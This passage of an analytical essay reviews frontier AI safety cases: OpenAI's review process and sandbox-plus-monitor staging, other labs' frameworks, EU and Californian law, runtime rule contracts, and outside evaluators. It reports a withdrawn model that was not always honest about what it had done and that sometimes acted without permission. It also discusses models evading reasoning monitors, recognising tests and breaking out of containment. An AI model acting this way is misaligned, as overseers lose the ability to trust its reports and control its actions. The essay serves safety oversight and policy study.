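2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
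3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff follow a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

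A run must also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI was still introducing these measures when it published them, so its account describes the intended process rather than how it has worked in practice.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the list a large improvement on current practice, but he does not think completing all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He is wary of arguments that enumerate risks, since they may leave some out. He would also count any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. Reviewers who need a demand frequency should also want blocked attempts counted, since each one is a demand on the safeguard.

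### Different layers at different stages

In November, OpenAI extended its approach beyond training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind network barriers, and has its strongest models try to break out. Later, the model needs access to more systems, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding product.

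This staging determines how much evidence the company needs about the AI itself. Suppose a model in training attempts 1,000 harmful actions a year. The sandbox fails to contain 1% of them, the monitor misses 10% of those, and the two fail independently. One harmful action a year then gets through. When employees start using the model for practical work, it has to leave the sandbox, and only the monitor remains. Keeping the rate at one a year then requires the model to attempt no more than ten. The safety case therefore has to show that the model attempts harmful actions a hundred times less often than it did in training, or that new controls make up the difference.

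The safety review is the natural place to ask for this evidence, but a model's good behaviour in the sandbox may not provide it. The model may have recognised the tests, and it has had no chance to misuse internet access because the sandbox has none.

Monitoring is also limited as evidence because a model may be able to evade it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU requirements, defines three risk tiers for loss of human control. A model at the second tier can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At the third, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. A safety case that relies on such monitoring must therefore show that the model is below the second tier, using evidence other than the monitor's lack of alerts.

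OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It also treats the result of any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible, but claiming that a model cannot evade its monitor requires an upper bound, so the claim is difficult to make.

For harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence elections, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address many of the risks better than testing before it. The safety case then depends almost entirely on the runtime layer. A reviewer should look especially hard for gaps in the layer's coverage, because an influence campaign can consist entirely of messages that look harmless individually.

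OpenAI went further on 30 November, proposing that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity may indicate how capable a model is, but it doesn't show whether a monitor works, so each threshold would also need a measurement of how often the monitor misses harmful actions by models of that capability.

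### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives runtime safeguards different weight for different hazards. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a chemical, biological or similar weapon. It therefore added classifiers that check conversations in real time, bounties for anyone who bypassed them, and a plan for fixing weaknesses quickly. These safeguards are central to the safety argument for this hazard because the model may have the dangerous knowledge.

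Anthropic's pilot risk report of October 2025 argued differently about sabotage by the model itself. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible, based largely on evidence that the model lacked consistent harmful goals and had limited ability to conceal a plan, with monitoring as further support. The argument would therefore hold even if the monitor were weak, but new evidence about the model's goals might defeat it. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used regular Risk Reports to present such arguments.

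The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a specified dangerous capability and, for some capabilities, before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind has proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a safeguard against deceptive models. It accepts that this may no longer be enough once a model can reason effectively in ways that people cannot monitor. All three developers therefore treat a reasoning monitor as temporary evidence, although none can say when it will stop being sufficient.

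### What the laws require

The EU and California both expect large developers to explain their safeguards, but in both places the developer writes the explanation.

| | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about safeguards | A report on each model that describes its safeguards and justifies why the remaining risk is acceptable | A published framework covering how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and judges whether they are adequate |
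| Outside assessment | Independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for cases where no suitable evaluator is available | The developer must describe its use of third parties, but the law does not require an independent audit |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
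| From when | Duties since August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers following in August 2026 | January 2026 |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must find another way to show that it meets the AI Act, the law behind the code. SB 53's framework requirement applies to developers of the largest models if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The EU code has the more useful rule for a safety case that relies on a runtime layer. The developer must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. OpenAI has adopted almost the same wording in its framework. For a monitor, those conditions might include a change of model, written reasoning that reveals less than before, or a published attack method. A condition such as "if the risk increases" would be too vague to act on.

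According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's law relies on developers, who hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York, where the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Ziosi thinks California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems, and verification will be weak until it does.

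### Whether an authority has accepted a frontier AI safety case

No authority appears to have publicly accepted or rejected a frontier AI safety case by the end of November 2026. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires official approval before release, so a developer can file its documents and proceed. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand further safeguards or restrict a model, which would in effect reject the developer's justification. This differs from ONR's power to withhold permission before a plant operates.

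According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails approved by a third party. A court might therefore be the first to consider who could approve such guardrails and against what standard.

The nearest thing to acceptance has come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and agreed with the overall assessment of the risk, but criticised parts of the argument. METR had no power to stop the model, which was already in use, but its review shows that outsiders can assess such a case in detail.

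### Safety as a contract enforced at runtime

With no official verdict, reviewers must choose among several views of how much a runtime layer should count. The most favourable is that an agent's safety should be expressed as a contract that software enforces on every action. Koch's approved-vendor check is a simple clause of such a contract. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a general language for writing such clauses as rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user.

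Its best supporting argument is that people can understand an agent's actions even when they cannot understand the model. An auditor can read a rule against sending money to an unapproved vendor, and the rule stays the same when the company changes models. Wang and colleagues found that their rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions in tests of simulated household robots, while adding only milliseconds of delay.

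For the coding agents, that result implies a pfd of up to 0.1 on the cases tested, which is about what ONR would allow for a complex layer. That is too high for the database owner, who needs 0.001. Rules written by an AI model did worse, catching about 71% of the hazards in the household tests. This suggests that the difficulty often lies in writing the contract, because even software that enforces every clause perfectly can't enforce one that nobody thought to include.

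In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra instead of releasing it with more rules. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and sometimes went ahead without permission. A runtime contract could catch some of this, because software can check the claim "I ran the tests" against the log and block tools the user has not authorised. But software cannot easily determine whether a summary is misleading, or whether a vague instruction covers a particular step.

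The contract view, like the aviation standard, is therefore strongest for harms that software can detect before they happen and stop without causing other harm. Few people would dispute that a company should use such rules for those harms. The view is much weaker when extended to everything an agent might do.

### Runtime checks as one fallible layer

The opposing view is that a safety case should not rely heavily on any runtime check, because all of them can fail. OpenAI reached this conclusion about sandboxes after the Hugging Face incident and now uses several kinds of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm or raise an alarm.

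The best argument for this view is that a new AI model may be better than its predecessor at finding flaws in the software that contains it, whereas a train does not get better at defeating its speed supervisor. In OpenAI's framework, a model at the highest tier for cyber offence can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Even a simple permission gate runs on an operating system that such a model might attack. The gate's 4,600 clean tests would not show whether the gate could withstand such an attack, because they all used ordinary commands.

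OpenAI has its strongest models attack their own containment, which is a sensible response because it tests the layer against the system it has to contain. However, the results apply only to the models that made the attempt and the length of time they spent trying.

This argument justifies caution about any single layer, but people can also misuse it. Claiming to have defence in depth, like claiming to have a gate, is not useful evidence if nobody has measured the layers or looked for causes that would defeat several at once. For example, a model that takes over the machine running both the sandbox and the monitor can defeat both layers through one flaw.

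### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues make the more basic objection that much of the research on frontier AI safety cases uses the term without following the practice behind it. Researchers typically begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests have not found a serious problem. Aviation engineers also test aircraft, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the tests are only part of the argument.

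Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce it, then decide whether what remains is acceptable. A developer worried about biological weapons would therefore first consider which information to leave out of the training data. It might then train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add guardrails for the requests that still get through. Because a runtime control layer is easy to add at the end, it can make developers more likely to write a safety case that covers only the guardrails and doesn't explain why they couldn't eliminate the hazard.

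Feakins and colleagues also find flaws in how safety cases are constructed. One published example links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument explaining how the evidence supports the claim. They suggest that arguments about an organisation's culture may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, and disagree with researchers who associate such arguments mainly with less capable systems. The staff dismissals, redactions and vetoes of late 2026 appear to support their view.

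They say that managers should consider the risks of a new model design before building it, and give the example of a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, three safety researchers raised almost the same concern inside OpenAI before the company dismissed them. A design that makes the reasoning unreadable also removes most of the value of a reasoning monitor, months before anybody writes the safety case for deployment.

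The criticism applies more to the earlier research than to OpenAI's later plans, which require a safety case before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues. But the September guidelines do not cover pre-training, when the model acquires most of its knowledge. OpenAI also reviews each stage separately, while Feakins and colleagues want one case that follows the system from design to retirement. Separate reviews can work if each carries forward the assumptions of the last. For example, if the training case assumes no internet access, reviewers at deployment should have to revisit every conclusion that depended on that assumption.

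Their example safety case shows how the branches for development, deployment and later monitoring might fit together. Its evidence comes from published research on various models, so it illustrates the structure but does not show that any real model is safe.

### Whether safety engineering transfers to AI

Some AI researchers doubt that the older methods can work at all. Engineers designed them for equipment that changes slowly and fails mostly in familiar ways. A frontier model may be replaced within months, develop abilities its makers did not expect and behave differently under test. OpenAI says it treats a rigorous safety case as a goal because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods may work poorly, and that formal proof is unlikely to work for large general-purpose networks.

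Extreme harms are also difficult to assess because engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The severity of the end of humanity is in effect unlimited, so even a tiny probability produces an unacceptable result. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a company stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because hardly any effort is disproportionate to preventing an unlimited harm. Society would have to set a tolerable probability directly, as ONR's targets do for large releases of radiation, and no government has done so for frontier AI.

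The objection is much stronger for the AI model than for the layer around it. Nobody can calculate how often a new model will attempt sabotage, but a permission gate is ordinary software, and its owner can check who can disable it, whether it fails open, and when it was last tested. Some older methods also need no failure rate for the AI, including the American practice of assuming that the protection software has failed.

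Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks that asking developers to argue for safety makes them reason worse, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers know this danger well. The Buncefield safety report, for example, partly described what the company hoped to do. OpenAI's dissent report is a promising remedy because it gives someone the job of arguing the other side, but its value will depend on how often a dissent changes or stops a run.

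### Developers as their own assessors

Self-assessment is defensible because the developer knows its model and safeguards best, and much of the evidence is secret for good reasons. Nuclear licensees also write their own safety cases, but in their case ONR can demand the evidence, inspect the site and refuse permission, whatever the licensee's managers have decided.

OpenAI's vetoes are a partial substitute. If three reviewers would each wrongly approve an unsafe run 30% of the time, and they judge independently, all three will make the mistake only 2.7% of the time. But if pressure to match a competitor sways all of them in one case out of five, they will wrongly approve at least 20% of unsafe runs. Such a common-cause failure is easy to imagine because all three work for the same company. Anews reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for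 industry-wide standards.

Outside assessors could break this link if they have enough access. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing four claims about whether models might covertly work against the company:

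- Training did not encourage such subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the fourth claim directly concerns a runtime layer, but the third depends on it, so Apollo should test the fourth before relying on the third.

The other assignments are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two organisations have not yet agreed the scope of a broader assessment of the monitors. Transluce has six weeks to examine the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training, and will see safety case documents. Thezvi welcomes the work but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For a runtime layer, such a check would cover much of what went wrong in July, when the monitors existed but nobody had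 applied them to the evaluation.

Assessors also need freedom to publish. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Hindustan Times reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from an earlier pilot. The same article says Anthropic agreed to give METR "employee-like access", with exceptions that include the design of its models.

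OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni added to doubts about this arrangement. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warn that their former colleagues may now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking about safety. They dispute this. Whoever is right, a reviewer who relies on employees to report a switched-off monitor has reason to ask whether they still feel free to do so.

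A shared standard could give assessors something to check other than a developer's own promises. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. The body would assess its own founders, so its independence would depend on who controls its funding and whether it can publish a refusal.
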